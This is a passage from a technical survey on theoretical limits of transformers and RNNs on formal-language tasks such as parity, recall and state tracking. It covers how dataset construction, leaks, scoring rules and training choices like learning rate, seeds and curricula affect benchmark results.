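Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) reach a more drastic conclusion in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*. If $\epsilon$ is positive and the network must beat a fixed margin of confidence at every length, it can compute only constant functions of the bits. That rules out even majority (whether a string has more ones than zeros), which transformers learned reliably in their experiments. Requiring a fixed margin at unlimited length is therefore too strict for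 predicting results on strings of a few hundred bits.

### Constructions with fewer special assumptions

The encoding $i/n$ is also unusual. The network needs to know the total length before it can encode the first symbol, and a language model that predicts each next symbol does not know it. Later constructions removed this requirement, but they introduced others:

- *A completely uniform transformer for parity* (2025) uses three layers and a position encoding that does not depend on the length. It works only if every position can see the whole string, which rules out the causal mask of language models.
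- Yang, Watson and colleagues (2025), in *The Transformer Cookbook*, a collection of techniques for writing algorithms into weights, need only two layers, allow a causal mask and use no position encoding. In exchange, they need hard attention and $\epsilon = 0$.
- Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026), in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, use four layers with soft attention, with or without a causal mask. Their position encoding does not depend on the length, and there is no layer normalization.

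The four-layer network also finds the position whose number equals the count of ones, but it does so by directing attention to that position. The position encoding contains large powers of $i$, so the attention score of the right position can exceed all others by an amount that grows as $n^6$. That position then receives nearly all the attention weight, and the network determines with high confidence whether its number is even or odd. Hahn's bound does not apply because the encoding grows without limit.

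The construction requires very large numbers and high precision. At position 1,000, the entry $i^{10}$ is $10^{30}$, whereas the largest number in the standard 16-bit format is 65,504. In the worst case, an intermediate value must also be accurate to about one part in $n^3$, or one part in a billion when $n = 1{,}000$, but 32-bit numbers are accurate only to about one part in 17 million.

None of these constructions, including the original, exactly matches the network that testers usually train, which combines soft attention, a causal mask, bounded position encodings and a positive $\epsilon$. Transformers can represent parity, but whether a particular network can do so needs checking.

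Kozachinskiy and colleagues also prove that one layer cannot compute parity, so two is the minimum. A single layer's output depends on fractions whose numerators and denominators are weighted sums of the input bits, so its decision depends on the signs of a fixed number of polynomials of limited degree. By an earlier theorem, the average number of bits whose individual flips change such a sign, called its average sensitivity, is only about $\sqrt{n}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Parity's average sensitivity is $n$, because flipping any bit changes it. A single layer can compute majority, whose average sensitivity is about $\sqrt{n}$.

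### The upper limit for a transformer that answers at once

Tasks harder than parity require a bound on transformers of any fixed depth. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) give one in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*. They assume log precision, which means that the network stores each number in a number of bits proportional to $\log n$, where $n$ is the input length. This is enough to point to any position in the input. For example, a pointer to one of 128,000 positions takes 17 bits.

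Under this assumption, a transformer can solve only problems in TC0. A threshold circuit of constant depth can carry out every operation in a layer, including the sum over all positions in attention. Since the number of layers is fixed, the circuit for the whole network also has constant depth. A transformer therefore cannot compose long sequences of permutations of five objects unless TC0 and NC1 are the same class. Linear RNNs also have limits, which depend on the matrices they allow.

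*Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0* (Chiang, 2024) shows that the TC0 limit on transformers still holds if the number of bits of precision grows as any fixed power of the input length $n$. The paper gives the example of formulas such as "(0 and not 1) or (not 0 and 1)". A transformer can check whether the brackets match, but deciding whether the formula is true is NC1-complete.

For a tester, the bound's main weakness is that it applies only to "large enough" inputs, with no length specified. It therefore does not rule out a transformer that composes 50 permutations correctly.

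### Precision, pause tokens and scratchpads

Actual hardware uses a fixed number of bits, which is stricter than log precision. As Strobl and colleagues explain, attention with fixed precision cannot spread its weight evenly over a very long string, because each weight of $1/n$ rounds to zero. With fixed precision, transformers drop from TC0 to AC0, which does not contain parity. Whether a 16-bit transformer can compute parity therefore depends on the idealization. Log precision is the better guide until the test strings become too long for 16 bits, after which fixed precision is better.

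Rounding and overflow rules also affect what a network can compute. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (London and Kanade, 2025) assumes that numbers too large for the format are capped at its maximum. If they wrapped around to the other end, addition would become a sum modulo a fixed number, and the network would no longer be confined to AC0. London and Kanade also find that rounding only the weights to a few bits need not reduce capacity, provided the values computed from the input keep log precision and the feedforward layers can still apply exact thresholds.

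Pause tokens are filler symbols, such as "...", added after the input. They carry no information but give the network more positions to compute with. With fixed precision, vectors whose length grows as $\log n$, and a number of pause tokens that grows as a power of the input length $n$, a transformer can compute everything in AC0. In the proof, each pause token stands for a gate or a wire of a circuit, the position encodings describe the wiring, and two transformer layers carry out one layer of gates.

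Without pause tokens, the same transformer can compute strictly less. A circuit whose size is at most some fixed power of $n$ can simulate it, but some problems in AC0 require larger circuits. This proof allows different weights for each input length. London and Kanade have only a weaker separation for the case where a single simple procedure must generate all the weights. With log precision, transformers with pause tokens compute exactly TC0, but nobody has proved that transformers without them compute less.

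London and Kanade also trained two-layer transformers on parity. With a causal mask and no pause tokens, accuracy fell to chance by 100 bits. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect up to 200 bits without the mask, and was even higher with the mask and one pause token per bit. All the networks needed extra training signals to learn anything, but the signals differed. The pause-token network was trained to output, for each $j$, whether the string contained at least $j$ ones, while the masked network without pause tokens was trained to output the parity so far. The experiment therefore does not isolate the effect of the pause tokens.

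A scratchpad adds more than pause tokens do because the network writes intermediate results and reads them before continuing, so each written symbol adds another sequential step. Pause tokens go through the layers all at once and add only parallel work. For parity, a transformer with a scratchpad can write the parity so far after each bit, so every step only has to look up the last result and the next bit. The same method works for permutations of five objects. London and Kanade report earlier proofs that transformers with scratchpads can solve exactly the problems in P, the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps bounded by a power of the input length.

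Looping, which means running the same layers repeatedly, lies between these two. In *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026) show that, once a transformer has enough padding, what it can compute depends mainly on its precision and the number of loops. Using hard or soft attention makes no difference, and neither does extra width, as long as each position has enough bits to tell the positions apart. The table combines their results with the earlier ones. In the table, "many" means as many as some fixed power of $n$, and $\text{TC}^d$ is like TC0 but allows circuits of depth proportional to $(\log n)^d$.

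| Bits per number | Additions to the transformer | What it can compute |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | none | part of AC0 |
| Fixed | many pause tokens | exactly AC0 |
| About $\log n$ | none | at most TC0 |
| About $\log n$ | many pause tokens | exactly TC0 |
| About $\log n$ | many pause tokens, layers looped about $(\log n)^d$ times | exactly $\text{TC}^d$ |
| About $\log n$ | scratchpad of many steps | exactly P |

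### Why Turing-completeness says little about a test

Siegelmann and Sontag proved in 1995 that recurrent networks can simulate any Turing machine if they have unlimited time to compute and their numbers can have unlimited digits. This doesn't contradict the bit-counting argument, which concerns a different kind of machine.

A number with unlimited digits can store an entire stack. If the stack is 0.27, dividing by 10 and adding 0.5 pushes a 5 onto it, giving 0.527. Multiplying by 10 and dropping the whole part pops the 5. Two such stacks can serve as a Turing machine's tape. A 32-bit floating-point number has only 24 significant bits, so its stack is full after 24 bits. In the usual test, an RNN also gets only one update per input symbol before it must answer, whereas a Turing machine may need far more steps than its input has symbols. Strobl and colleagues note that results of this kind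 have made RNNs look stronger in theory than they are in practice.

Similar proofs exist for transformers that can write an unlimited number of intermediate symbols. According to *Rethinking the Role of Positional Encoding* (2026), this holds even for a transformer that sees only a sliding window of recent symbols and has no position encoding. Its precision has to grow only as the logarithm of the window's length, which is much more realistic. But these proofs still require unlimited steps, so they don't apply to a network that must answer as soon as the string ends.

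### Matching a theorem to a network

Before relying on a theorem, a tester can compare it with the planned network on these points:

1. Find out what counts as success. The output may only have to fall on the right side of a threshold, or it may have to beat a fixed margin. The two-layer parity network meets the first standard at every length and, with a positive $\epsilon$, fails the second.
2. For a recurrent network, multiply the number of entries in the state by the bits per entry. Compare the result with the number of bits that the task requires the network to remember at the longest test length.
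3. Check the precision and the rounding rule. If there is a construction, load its weights in the number format planned for training and run it up to the longest test length.
4. Compare the position encodings and the mask. Note whether the encoding uses the total length, whether its values grow with position, and whether the output position can see the whole string.
5. Look up $\epsilon$ in the code. A proof that sets it to zero does not carry over to a network that uses 0.00001.
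6. Compare the layers, heads and width, and see whether any of them grow with the input. Yang and colleagues recommend stating how the number of weights grows with the maximum length, and how hard the weights are to compute, since unrestricted dependence on length could hide the answers in the weights.
7. Count every symbol between the end of the input and the answer. Filler symbols and written intermediate results both change which theorem applies.
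8. See whether the theorem gives an actual length. Counting bits does, so it can predict failure on a particular test. The TC0 bound does not, so it can only warn that failure must come eventually if TC0 and NC1 differ and the task is NC1-complete.

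## Building the data and deciding what the network must answer

Once the tester has a suitable theorem, they have to build the data and decide what the network must answer. These choices can change a score more than changing the architecture does. They can also result in a test of a much easier skill than the intended one.

### Accept or reject, next symbol, or output string

The same language can be used for three different tasks. If the language consists of a's followed by an equal number of b's, a recognizer reads aaabbb and accepts it, a next-symbol predictor reads aaab and must predict another b, and a transducer reads aaa and writes bbb.

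The Chomsky hierarchy and the circuit classes usually rank recognition tasks. Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues (2025), in *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages*, argue that experiments with transducers, such as those of Delétang and colleagues, therefore test a parallel hierarchy of string-to-string functions, which theorists understand less well. Checking an answer can also be easier than producing it. Checking that 12 is the square root of 150, rounded down, takes two multiplications, but finding 12 takes more work.

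Delétang and colleagues chose transduction because a recognizer must learn from wrong strings as well as right ones, and there is no general way to construct a finite set of wrong strings that is enough to teach a language. A transducer needs only inputs and their correct outputs. It also gets more feedback, since reversing a string of 40 symbols gives it 40 output symbols to learn from, while a recognizer gets one bit from the same string.

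Next-symbol prediction needs no wrong strings either, but it is harder to score because several continuations are often right. After aaa, both a and b are possible. Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2023), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Generalization for Grammar Induction*, describe two ways to score it. The first scores only the steps where the rules allow a single continuation, which in this language are the steps after the first b. The second requires the network, at every step, to give each permitted symbol a probability above a small threshold and every other symbol a probability at or below it. Bracket languages need the second method because a new bracket may open at any point.

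The first method can pass a network that has learned almost nothing. Suppose a network predicts another b after every b. In a string with 1,000 b's, it must predict the other 999 b's and the end marker after seeing the first b. It misses only the end marker, which is the only step that requires counting, and still scores 99.9%. With a tolerance of 1%, it would pass on every string with at least 100 b's. For this reason, Lan and colleagues warn testers to choose the tolerance carefully.

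Different criteria also make studies hard to compare. In the earlier work that Lan and colleagues surveyed, LSTMs trained on strings with up to 30 a's passed a next-symbol test up to 1,000 a's. In another study, LSTMs trained on strings with up to 100 a's had to accept or reject strings, and they began to accept invalid strings at 256 a's.

### Answering at the end or at every step

A task can require one answer after the last symbol or a running answer after each symbol. Hartl, Zólyomi and colleagues (2026) graded only the final answer in state-tracking tests of the new linear RNN they proposed in *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention*. Merrill and colleagues asked for the combined result after every move. With running answers, a string of 40 bits gives the network 40 answers to learn from instead of one, and the early ones are easy.

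Butoi and colleagues tested whether such extra training goals help. In some runs, the network also had to mark, at each position of a string in the language, which symbols could come next, including the end marker. A string in the parity language can end only when the number of ones so far is odd, so marking where it can end requires the network to report the running parity. None of the ten simple RNNs trained only to accept or reject strings scored above 53% on the test. With the extra goal, the average rose to 71% and the best run reached 100%.

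The transformer gained much less. In the runs the researchers selected, its accuracy rose from 71% to 97% on the training strings, but only from 53% to 56% on average in testing. The extra lessons helped it fit the data but not learn the general rule.

Extra training objectives can also hurt performance. In one set of ten runs, LSTMs learning to accept or reject strings also had to predict the next symbol, as a language model does. All ten failed on parity, whereas LSTMs trained only to accept or reject averaged 71% accuracy. Across all the languages, accept-or-reject training alone was the best choice more often than any other.

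Running answers also complicate scoring. On strings of 500 symbols, a network that tracks parity correctly for 100 symbols and then guesses gets about 60% of all positions right but only 50% of the final answers. Its exact-match accuracy, the share of strings with every position right, is practically zero.

### Choosing the right strings

Butoi and colleagues developed a general method for building recognition datasets and released theirs as a benchmark called FLaRe (Formal Language Recognition). For each language, the method needs only a program that samples strings in the language within a range of lengths and a program that checks whether a string belongs to it. Each example is equally likely to be in the language or outside it, so guessing scores 50%.

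For a regular language, the sampler walks through the automaton. At each state, it chooses with equal probability among the possible next symbols and, if the state is accepting, stopping. Without further control, the strings are very short. The parity walk stops with probability 1/3 whenever the number of ones is odd, so its strings average six symbols and almost never reach 500.

The researchers therefore pick the length first, with every possible length equally likely. Their program then computes, for each state, the probability of finishing in exactly $i$ more symbols, for all values of $i$ at once. The walk weights each next symbol by its chance of leading to a finish at the chosen length. For example, with one symbol left and an even number of ones so far, it must pick a 1.

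This method does not make all strings of one length equally likely, which can leave a faint clue. In the two-state parity automaton, the option to stop takes probability away from the other moves when the count of ones is odd, so the walk favors strings that spend more time with an even count. The calculated share of ones in long accepted strings is about 48%, compared with 50% in random strings, or 240 ones against 250 at 500 symbols. A network that only measured the share of ones could therefore score several points above chance on the longest strings.

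Majority is the language of bit strings with more ones than zeros. How many test strings have nearly equal numbers of each depends on the sampling. For strings in the language, FLaRe picks the number of ones uniformly, from just over half the string to all of it, so only a tenth of them have between 50% and 55% ones. A network that wrongly required 55% ones would still accept the other nine tenths and reject every string outside the language, scoring about 95%. If the bits were independent and random instead, most strings would be close to the boundary, since nearly all strings of 500 symbols would have between 215 and 285 ones.

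Random bracket strings are often too shallow to test nesting. A balanced string of 100 brackets can be nested 50 deep, but if all such strings are equally likely, the average maximum depth is only about 11. At 500 brackets it is about 27, out of a possible 250. A network that could keep track of only 45 open brackets would handle nearly all of these strings. A test of nesting therefore needs a sampler that controls depth as well as length. FLaRe's bracket language limits depth to three, regardless of string length.

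### Making the wrong strings

Random strings are the simplest wrong strings to make, but they are often too easy to reject. One FLaRe language, Repeat 01, contains only repetitions of 01. A random string breaks this pattern within its first ten symbols 99.9% of the time, so a network could reject nearly all random strings by reading only those ten symbols.

Butoi and colleagues therefore make only about half of the wrong strings this way. For the rest, they take a right string and apply random edits, each inserting, replacing or deleting one symbol. Half of these strings get a single edit, a quarter get two, and so on. They then run the membership check and discard any string that is still right, such as a parity string whose only edit was an extra 0. This works only if wrong strings are common enough to find by trial. SymSeq, Zajzon and colleagues' generator, can also produce strings that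 break a language's rules.

On Repeat 01 and the bracket language, the transformer performed worst on incorrect strings one or two edits away from a correct one, even though its training data contained many of them.

### What the networks learned

Butoi and colleagues trained simple RNNs, LSTMs and causally masked transformers on 18 languages, from regular to context-sensitive. Many are recognition versions of the tasks that Delétang and colleagues used. In Binary Addition, for example, the network has to accept 110+01=10100, which is 3 + 2 = 5 with the lowest digit first.

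Every network had five layers and about 64,000 parameters. Each language had 10,000 training strings of 0 to 40 symbols and 5,010 test strings of 0 to 500 symbols. The researchers tried four combinations of training goals, with ten runs of each.

The table shows five of the languages. The first number in each pair is the average of ten runs with the most successful combination of goals. The second is the best of 40 runs in a separate experiment with longer validation strings. The last column gives the best runs from the earlier transduction study, in the order transformer, RNN, LSTM.

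| Language | A string belongs if | Transformer | Simple RNN | LSTM | As transduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | it starts with 1 | 98 / 100 | 80 / 100 | 94 / 100 | not tested |
| Even Pairs | its first and last bits are equal | 99 / 100 | 60 / 100 | 83 / 100 | 96.4, 100, 100 |
| Majority | it has more ones than zeros | 97 / 100 | 90 / 95 | 95 / 100 | not tested |
| Parity | it has an odd number of ones | 56 / 60 | 71 / 100 | 90 / 100 | 52.0, 100, 100 |
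| Modular Arithmetic* | the result after the equals sign is right, modulo 5 | 69 / 88 | 100 / 100 | 98 / 100 | 24.2, 100, 100 |

*All scores are percentages. Guessing scores 50%, except in the transduction version of the starred task, where it scores 20%. That version also multiplies before it adds or subtracts, while the recognition version works from left to right.*

The transformer did best where one or two bits decide the answer, or where flipping a single bit rarely changes it. Its 56% on Parity is even weaker than it looks, because about 8% of the test strings are within the training lengths of up to 40 symbols. A network that got those right and guessed on the rest would score 54%.

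On Even Pairs, the ranking is the reverse of what Delétang and colleagues found. Both versions require a single yes-or-no answer, so the form of the answer can't explain the reversal. Delétang and colleagues drew new strings throughout training, whereas Butoi and colleagues reused a fixed set that included near misses. The networks also differed in depth and other details, so neither study shows which difference caused it.

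The reversal also concerns reliability rather than capacity, since the best run of every architecture counted as a success in both studies. When the simple RNN was trained only to accept or reject strings, even the run the researchers selected got just 55% of its training strings right, so it had failed to learn the task even at the lengths it was trained on.

### What the two validation sets measure

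Butoi and colleagues used validation sets, which are strings not used directly to adjust the network's weights, to decide when to lower the learning rate (the size of each adjustment), when to stop training, and which saved version of the network to keep. They made two such sets of 1,000 strings each. The set for measuring inductive bias has strings of 0 to 40 symbols, so it does not favor any particular way of handling longer strings. The set for measuring expressivity has strings of up to 80 symbols.

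The second name, "expressivity", overstates what the score measures. The longer strings help to choose among networks, but each network still has to find the general rule from training strings of at most 40 symbols. For example, transformers have an "expressivity" score of 60% on parity, although the hand-built constructions show that they can represent it.

The comparison between the two experiments also mixes the change in validation strings with a change in reporting, because one experiment reports the average of ten runs and the other the best test score from 40. With the same training goals, the simple RNN averaged 60% and 61% on Even Pairs with the two validation sets, and its best run reached 100% with either. Its rise from 60% to 100% between the experiments therefore does not show that longer validation strings help much.

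Selecting with the short set sometimes gave the better network. On a task that simulates a stack, an LSTM selected this way scored 98.7%, while the "expressivity" score was 91%. A transformer selected with the short set reached 63% on Parity. The second number in each pair is therefore best read as the highest score found in 40 attempts.

### How "times 0" leaks the answer

A task leaks when a shortcut gives the right answer to many test strings without the skill the task is meant to measure. For example, in arithmetic modulo 5 worked from left to right, multiplying by 0 always makes the running value 0, so the answer to 4+3×0+2−1 depends only on +2−1.

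If all five digits and the three operators +, − and × are equally likely, an operation is "times 0" with probability 1/3 × 1/5 = 1/15. The whole string affects the answer only if none of its $k$ operations is "times 0", which has probability $(14/15)^k$. This probability is about 25% after 20 operations and 6% after 40.

A network that used only the last 20 operations would therefore have enough information to answer correctly on about 75% of longer strings. If it guessed on the rest, it would be correct about 80% of the time overall. It would score the same on strings of 50 operations as on strings of 5,000, and a reader could easily mistake this for partial length generalization.

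A running sum does not have this problem, because adding a number never erases the previous total. A network that overlooks a single number gets the right final answer only if that number was 0, however long the string is. Multiplication modulo 5 also avoids it if the multiplier is never 0, since multiplying by 1, 2, 3 or 4 can be undone. Hartl and colleagues use the same digits and operators but multiply before adding, which also removes most of the problem. In 3+4×0, for example, multiplying by 0 erases the 4 but not the 3.

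In FLaRe's version, the leak also affects which wrong strings end up in the data. A random string of digits and operators is almost never a valid expression, and inserting or deleting one symbol breaks the alternation of digits and operators. Replacing one digit with another keeps the expression valid, but if the change comes early in a long string, a later "times 0" usually cancels its effect. The string is then still correct, so the program discards it. A network can therefore reject nearly all the remaining wrong strings without doing any arithmetic.

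By an estimate from the sampling recipe, a network that accepted every valid expression without calculating anything would score about 98.7% at the training lengths and 99.6% on the test. The simple RNN, listed at 100% in the table, scored 98.6% on its training strings and 99.7% on the test. Its score is therefore no evidence that it learned arithmetic, since a network that had learned arithmetic would also have got the training strings right.

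### What partial solutions score

Other FLaRe scores also reflect format checking. In Cycle Navigation, a string lists moves around a five-place cycle and then gives the final position. All three architectures had a best score of 93%. Butoi and colleagues examined the errors and found that the networks struggled with strings that had the right format but the wrong final digit. Larger networks, more near misses and more training data did not help. Yet RNNs and LSTMs had scored 100% when Delétang and colleagues had them output the position.

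In Binary Addition, the LSTM reached 92% as a recognizer and 55.5% as a transducer. The higher score does not show that the LSTM could add, because its only errors as a recognizer were accepting wrong sums in the right format.

A network can sometimes score well using only the length of a string. Unmarked Reversal consists of bit strings followed by their own reverse, so every valid string has even length. A network that accepts all strings of even length and rejects the others would classify every valid string correctly. It would also reject half of the random invalid strings and about 57% of the edited ones, because an insertion or deletion changes the length. Its total score would be about 77%. The LSTM averaged 76%, with a standard deviation of one percentage point over ten runs, so it may have learned nothing more than this rule.

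The same problem arises with permutations of three objects. Guessing among the six possible arrangements scores 16.7%. A network that computes only whether the number of swaps was odd or even can rule out three arrangements and score 33.3% by guessing among the rest. Hartl and colleagues give both figures.

In their version every input is a swap, so the length of the string determines whether the number of swaps is odd or even. They tested at 128, 256, 512 and 1,024 swaps, all even, so a network that always answered "original order" would score 33.3% as well. If the inputs included "do nothing", the length would no longer determine this, but a network that tracked only whether the number of swaps was odd or even would still score 33.3%.

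A tester can measure such baselines before training anything by running a few simple programs on the test set. One might check only the format, another only the length, and a third only the last 20 symbols. The highest score is a better reference point than random guessing.

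## Ruling out poor training before blaming the architecture

A low score on a well-built test may still result from poor training. Before treating the score as evidence against an architecture, a tester has to vary the learning rate, the random starting weights, the network's width and depth, the length of training and the choice of examples at each stage. In recent experiments, each of these has determined whether a network succeeded or failed.

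### Narrow windows of learning rates

Linear RNNs usually do worse than transformers on recall. Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025), in *Revisiting Associative Recall in Modern Recurrent Models*, asked whether these models cannot represent the solution or training fails to find it. Their study took over 3,000 training runs and about 20,000 hours of GPU time.

In the main task, a network reads pairs of keys and values, such as A 6 I 9 C 7, and must then give the values of several keys. The keys and values all come from one vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, and the pairing changes with every string, so the network cannot memorize it. The hardest version has 64 pairs in a string of 512 tokens. Each network was tested on strings of the same length as those it trained on.

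Two-layer transformers solved the task over a wide range of learning rates. Mamba and Hyena (a model built on long convolutions, which are weighted sums over earlier positions) scored near zero at most rates and close to 100% at a few. An earlier study by Arora and colleagues, which tried more widely spaced rates, suggested that recurrent models need a width roughly equal to the sequence length. Mamba did poorly on long sequences with that study's rates, but with a finer set it solved them at widths far below the sequence length. Hyena also improved, but at small widths it still scored well below the transformer.

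Boesch and Wee (2026), in *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, give figures for two other recurrent models on a similar task with 32 pairs. They used five seeds (numbers that fix the random starting weights) at each rate:

| Learning rate | Mamba-2 | Gated DeltaNet with a short convolution |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 86.7% | 96.7% |
| 0.003 | 95.5% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 60.6% | 33.0% |

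Okpekpe and Orvieto suspect that the narrow learning-rate windows come from decay. Mamba multiplies its state by factors below 1, so the influence of an early symbol shrinks at every step, and so does the training signal about it. With a factor of 0.9, only about 0.003% of that influence is left after 100 steps. DeltaNet can replace one stored association without shrinking the rest, and it tolerated about as wide a range of learning rates as the transformer did. This fits their explanation, which they have not proved.

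### Width, depth and the one-layer reversal

The ranking reversed with a single layer. Mamba reached 99% on recall, while the transformer scored 2%, and increasing its width to 2,048 did not help.

Attention needs two steps for this task. In the first layer, each position copies the symbol before it, so the position that holds 7 also records that C came before it. In the second layer, the query C matches that record and retrieves the 7. Researchers call this pair of attention heads an induction circuit. A one-layer transformer has no such record to search. When Okpekpe and Orvieto added a short convolution that mixed neighbouring symbols before the keys were computed, the one-layer transformer reached 99%. The one-layer transformer in Bhattamishra's proof does not have this problem because its query specifies a position rather than a neighbouring symbol.

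Matching networks by parameter count does not guarantee a fair comparison either. Okpekpe and Orvieto also trained networks to copy strings:

| Network | Layers | Width | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 12 | 1,024 | 150 million | 100% |
| Mamba | 12 | 1,024 | 80 million | 0% |
| Mamba | 24 | 1,024 | 150 million | 16% |
| Mamba | 12 | 1,408 | 150 million | 100% |

Someone who matched the transformer's size by adding layers would have concluded that Mamba cannot copy these strings. The state of a Mamba layer grows in proportion to its width, so the 24-layer network had about 45% more total state than the wide network that succeeded. A lack of storage therefore does not explain the 24-layer network's failure.

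### What tuning cannot fix

Okpekpe and Orvieto conclude that transformers and state-space models differ mainly in how well they train, not in what they can express. Their experiments support this only for small amounts of information. A token from a vocabulary of 8,192 carries 13 bits, so 64 pairs of tokens carry at most 1,664 bits. A Mamba layer of width 64 normally has a state of 2,048 numbers, or 32,768 bits at 16 bits each. A single well-tuned layer of this size solved the version with 16 pairs.

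The bit-counting limit still applies to larger tests. Beyond about 2,500 pairs, the values alone would carry more bits than that layer can hold, whatever the learning rate. A transformer's memory grows with the input, so the two architectures differ in capacity, but these tests were too small to show it.

Recall can also break down well before the state runs out of bits. *Latest Exact Match Attention* (Brösamle, 2026) trained a two-layer Gated DeltaNet on a curriculum that gradually increased the number of key-value pairs. The model's accuracy still fell once there were too many pairs. The values carried at most 49,152 bits, while the state had room for at least 131,072 at 16 bits per number. Recall probably failed because the model stores each value along the direction of its key. At most 64 keys of 64 numbers each can be mutually perpendicular, so further associations begin to overlap.

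The transformer in the same study still solved the task as the number of pairs grew, but it too needed the curriculum. When Brösamle trained it directly on larger numbers of pairs, it did not learn a solution. So although transformers tolerated different learning rates in the other study, they do not always learn recall easily.

### Seeds, training length and which run to report

The same architecture can score very differently depending on the random seed. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrent Looped Transformer*, propose a transformer whose upper layers also receive their own output from the previous symbol. They trained several versions with three seeds each. On arithmetic modulo 5 without brackets, where guessing gives 20%, a version with four such recurrent layers scored 17.6%, 19.5% and 99.0% on sequences of the lengths used in training. The mean, 45.4%, is far from all three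 scores.

Training length mattered as much. An ordinary transformer averaged 64.0% on this task after 2,000 steps and 99.1% in runs of 5,000 steps. Stopping at 2,000 steps would have made transformers look unreliable on the task even at the lengths they train on. But longer training did not help every network. The version with four recurrent layers still averaged only 46.5%. The exact stopping point can matter too. One parity run went from 100% at step 500 to 48% at step 600 and back to 100% at step 700.

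Running too few seeds can also make two architectures appear to differ when they don't. Boesch and Wee compared DeltaNet with and without decay. The version without decay led by 32 percentage points after three seeds, but after 20 the averages were 56.1% and 51.8%, a gap that chance could easily explain.

The best run shows whether training can find a solution at all, since one genuine success is enough, however many other runs fail. But the best score tends to rise with the number of runs, so each architecture should get the same number, and the report should state that number. Judging reliability requires the results of every run. When runs either succeed or stay near chance, the success rate is more informative than the mean score.

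Failed runs are weaker evidence against an architecture than they seem. If each run has a 30% chance of success, three runs will all fail about 34% of the time, and ten runs about 3%. Even ten failures in ten runs rule out only success rates above about 26%, with 95% confidence.

Okpekpe and Orvieto picked the best learning rate for each network and then reported the mean over three seeds. This separates finding good settings from measuring how reliably they work. A tester can improve on this method by using new seeds for the final score, because a setting chosen partly because of lucky runs will otherwise look better than it is.

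### A recall limit that gave way to a curriculum

Boesch and Wee found a failure that looked like a limit of the architecture. Their networks read four key-value pairs, then distractors, then one key, and had to output the value paired with that key. Guessing scores 1.9%. Boesch and Wee tested three kinds of fixed-state recurrence at three lengths, with five seeds each, and all 45 runs scored between 1.4% and 2.3%. All 15 transformer runs scored 100%.

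Lack of storage was an unlikely cause of the failures with distractors. Without distractors, a smaller Gated DeltaNet with the same kind of convolution recalled about 98% of values from 32 pairs. A network that runs out of storage should also get gradually worse as the load grows. A Gated DeltaNet without the convolution showed this pattern, scoring 100% on 8 pairs, 97% on 16 and 45% on 32. But with distractors, the networks were already at chance on four pairs in the shortest strings.

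Boesch and Wee suspected that the networks never learned which symbols to keep, since a single answer at the end of each string gives very little guidance. They left the architecture unchanged and randomly varied the distance between the pairs and the query, from zero to the full distance. In tests at the full distance, 7 of 10 seeds now scored above 80%, and 5 of those reached 100%.

The researchers compare this with 1 success in 10 runs without the curriculum. A difference this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time if the curriculum had no effect. But the runs without the curriculum also had four scored queries per string instead of one. When both groups had four queries, 6 of 10 runs succeeded with the curriculum and 1 of 10 without it, which raises the probability to 6%. When both had one query, 7 of 10 succeeded with the curriculum and 0 of 5 without it, for a probability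 of about 3%. The size of the curriculum's effect is therefore uncertain, but the successful runs show that the architecture can do the task.

Longer strings needed better curricula. In a harder version of the task, the distractors reused the keys from the original pairs. With strings of 256 tokens, training with random distances failed in all 9 runs, while training with gradually increasing distances succeeded in 4 of 5. At 512 tokens, training failed in all 6 runs when the distance grew on a fixed timetable, but succeeded in all 6 when the distance grew only while the network's accuracy stayed above 60%. A tester who had stopped after the fixed timetable would have mistaken a fault in the timetable for a limit on the length the architecture could handle.

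The curriculum that helped the recurrences made the task harder for transformers. Transformers with a learned vector for each position failed in all five runs because the pairs no longer stayed in the same place. Those with RoPE, which depends on relative position, succeeded in 6 of 10 runs. Giving every architecture the same training can therefore put some at a disadvantage. It is fairer to give each one an equal budget for finding training that suits it.

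### How the scoring rule changes the result

Even after good training, the scoring rule can make a network look almost perfect or nearly useless. Zhang and colleagues scored the same networks on permutations of five objects by the share of all intermediate arrangements they got right, the share of final arrangements they got right, and exact-match accuracy.

The networks were trained on 32 swaps and tested on up to 512. At 512 swaps, the version with four recurrent layers got 91.2% of all arrangements right but only 55.7% of the final ones, so errors were more common late in the string. Its exact-match accuracy was at most 55.7%, since an exact match requires the final arrangement to be right.

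The ordinary transformer got 9.3% of all arrangements right and 0.85% of the final ones, close to the 0.83% expected from guessing. A network that tracked the first 44 swaps correctly and then guessed would also get about 9.3% of all arrangements right. The final score alone would not show this early success, but the score over all positions could suggest that a network has some ability to track 512 swaps when it has none.

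Exact match is especially severe on long strings. If a network is right at each position with probability 97%, and its errors are independent, it gets all 128 positions right with probability

$$0.97^{128} \approx 0.02.$$

If errors were independent, a model tested on strings of about 128 positions would need to be right at about 99.92% of them, or make roughly one error in 1,200, to reach 90% exact match. Real errors are rarely independent, since one wrong state usually leads to more. Accuracy of 97% per position could give 97% exact match if all the errors fell in 3% of the strings, or 0% if every string contained three or four errors. A tester therefore needs both scores, preferably with accuracy plotted against position.

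### What the Tasklets scores show

*Tasklets* (Zuhri, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark released in November, had several of these problems. It trained 24 architectures, with roughly 150,000 to 200,000 parameters each, on 16 tasks, including recall, copying, counting, stacks and state tracking. Each combination of architecture and task got three learning rates, one seed and at most 12,500 training steps. The test strings had the same format as the training strings.

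A run of the benchmark takes about seven minutes on a consumer graphics card, and all 1,152 runs took about 134 hours. The benchmark is well suited to showing what a new architecture learns easily under standard settings. A high score shows that the architecture has weights that can do the task on strings like those in training. A low score needs more careful interpretation, because the cause could be poor training rather than the architecture.

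Both state-tracking tasks use strings of 128 inputs and require an answer after each input. One task is to compute a running sum modulo 10, and the other is to compose permutations of five objects from the group $A_5$. Transformers and linear RNNs scored near zero on both, while the nonlinear RNNs did much better.

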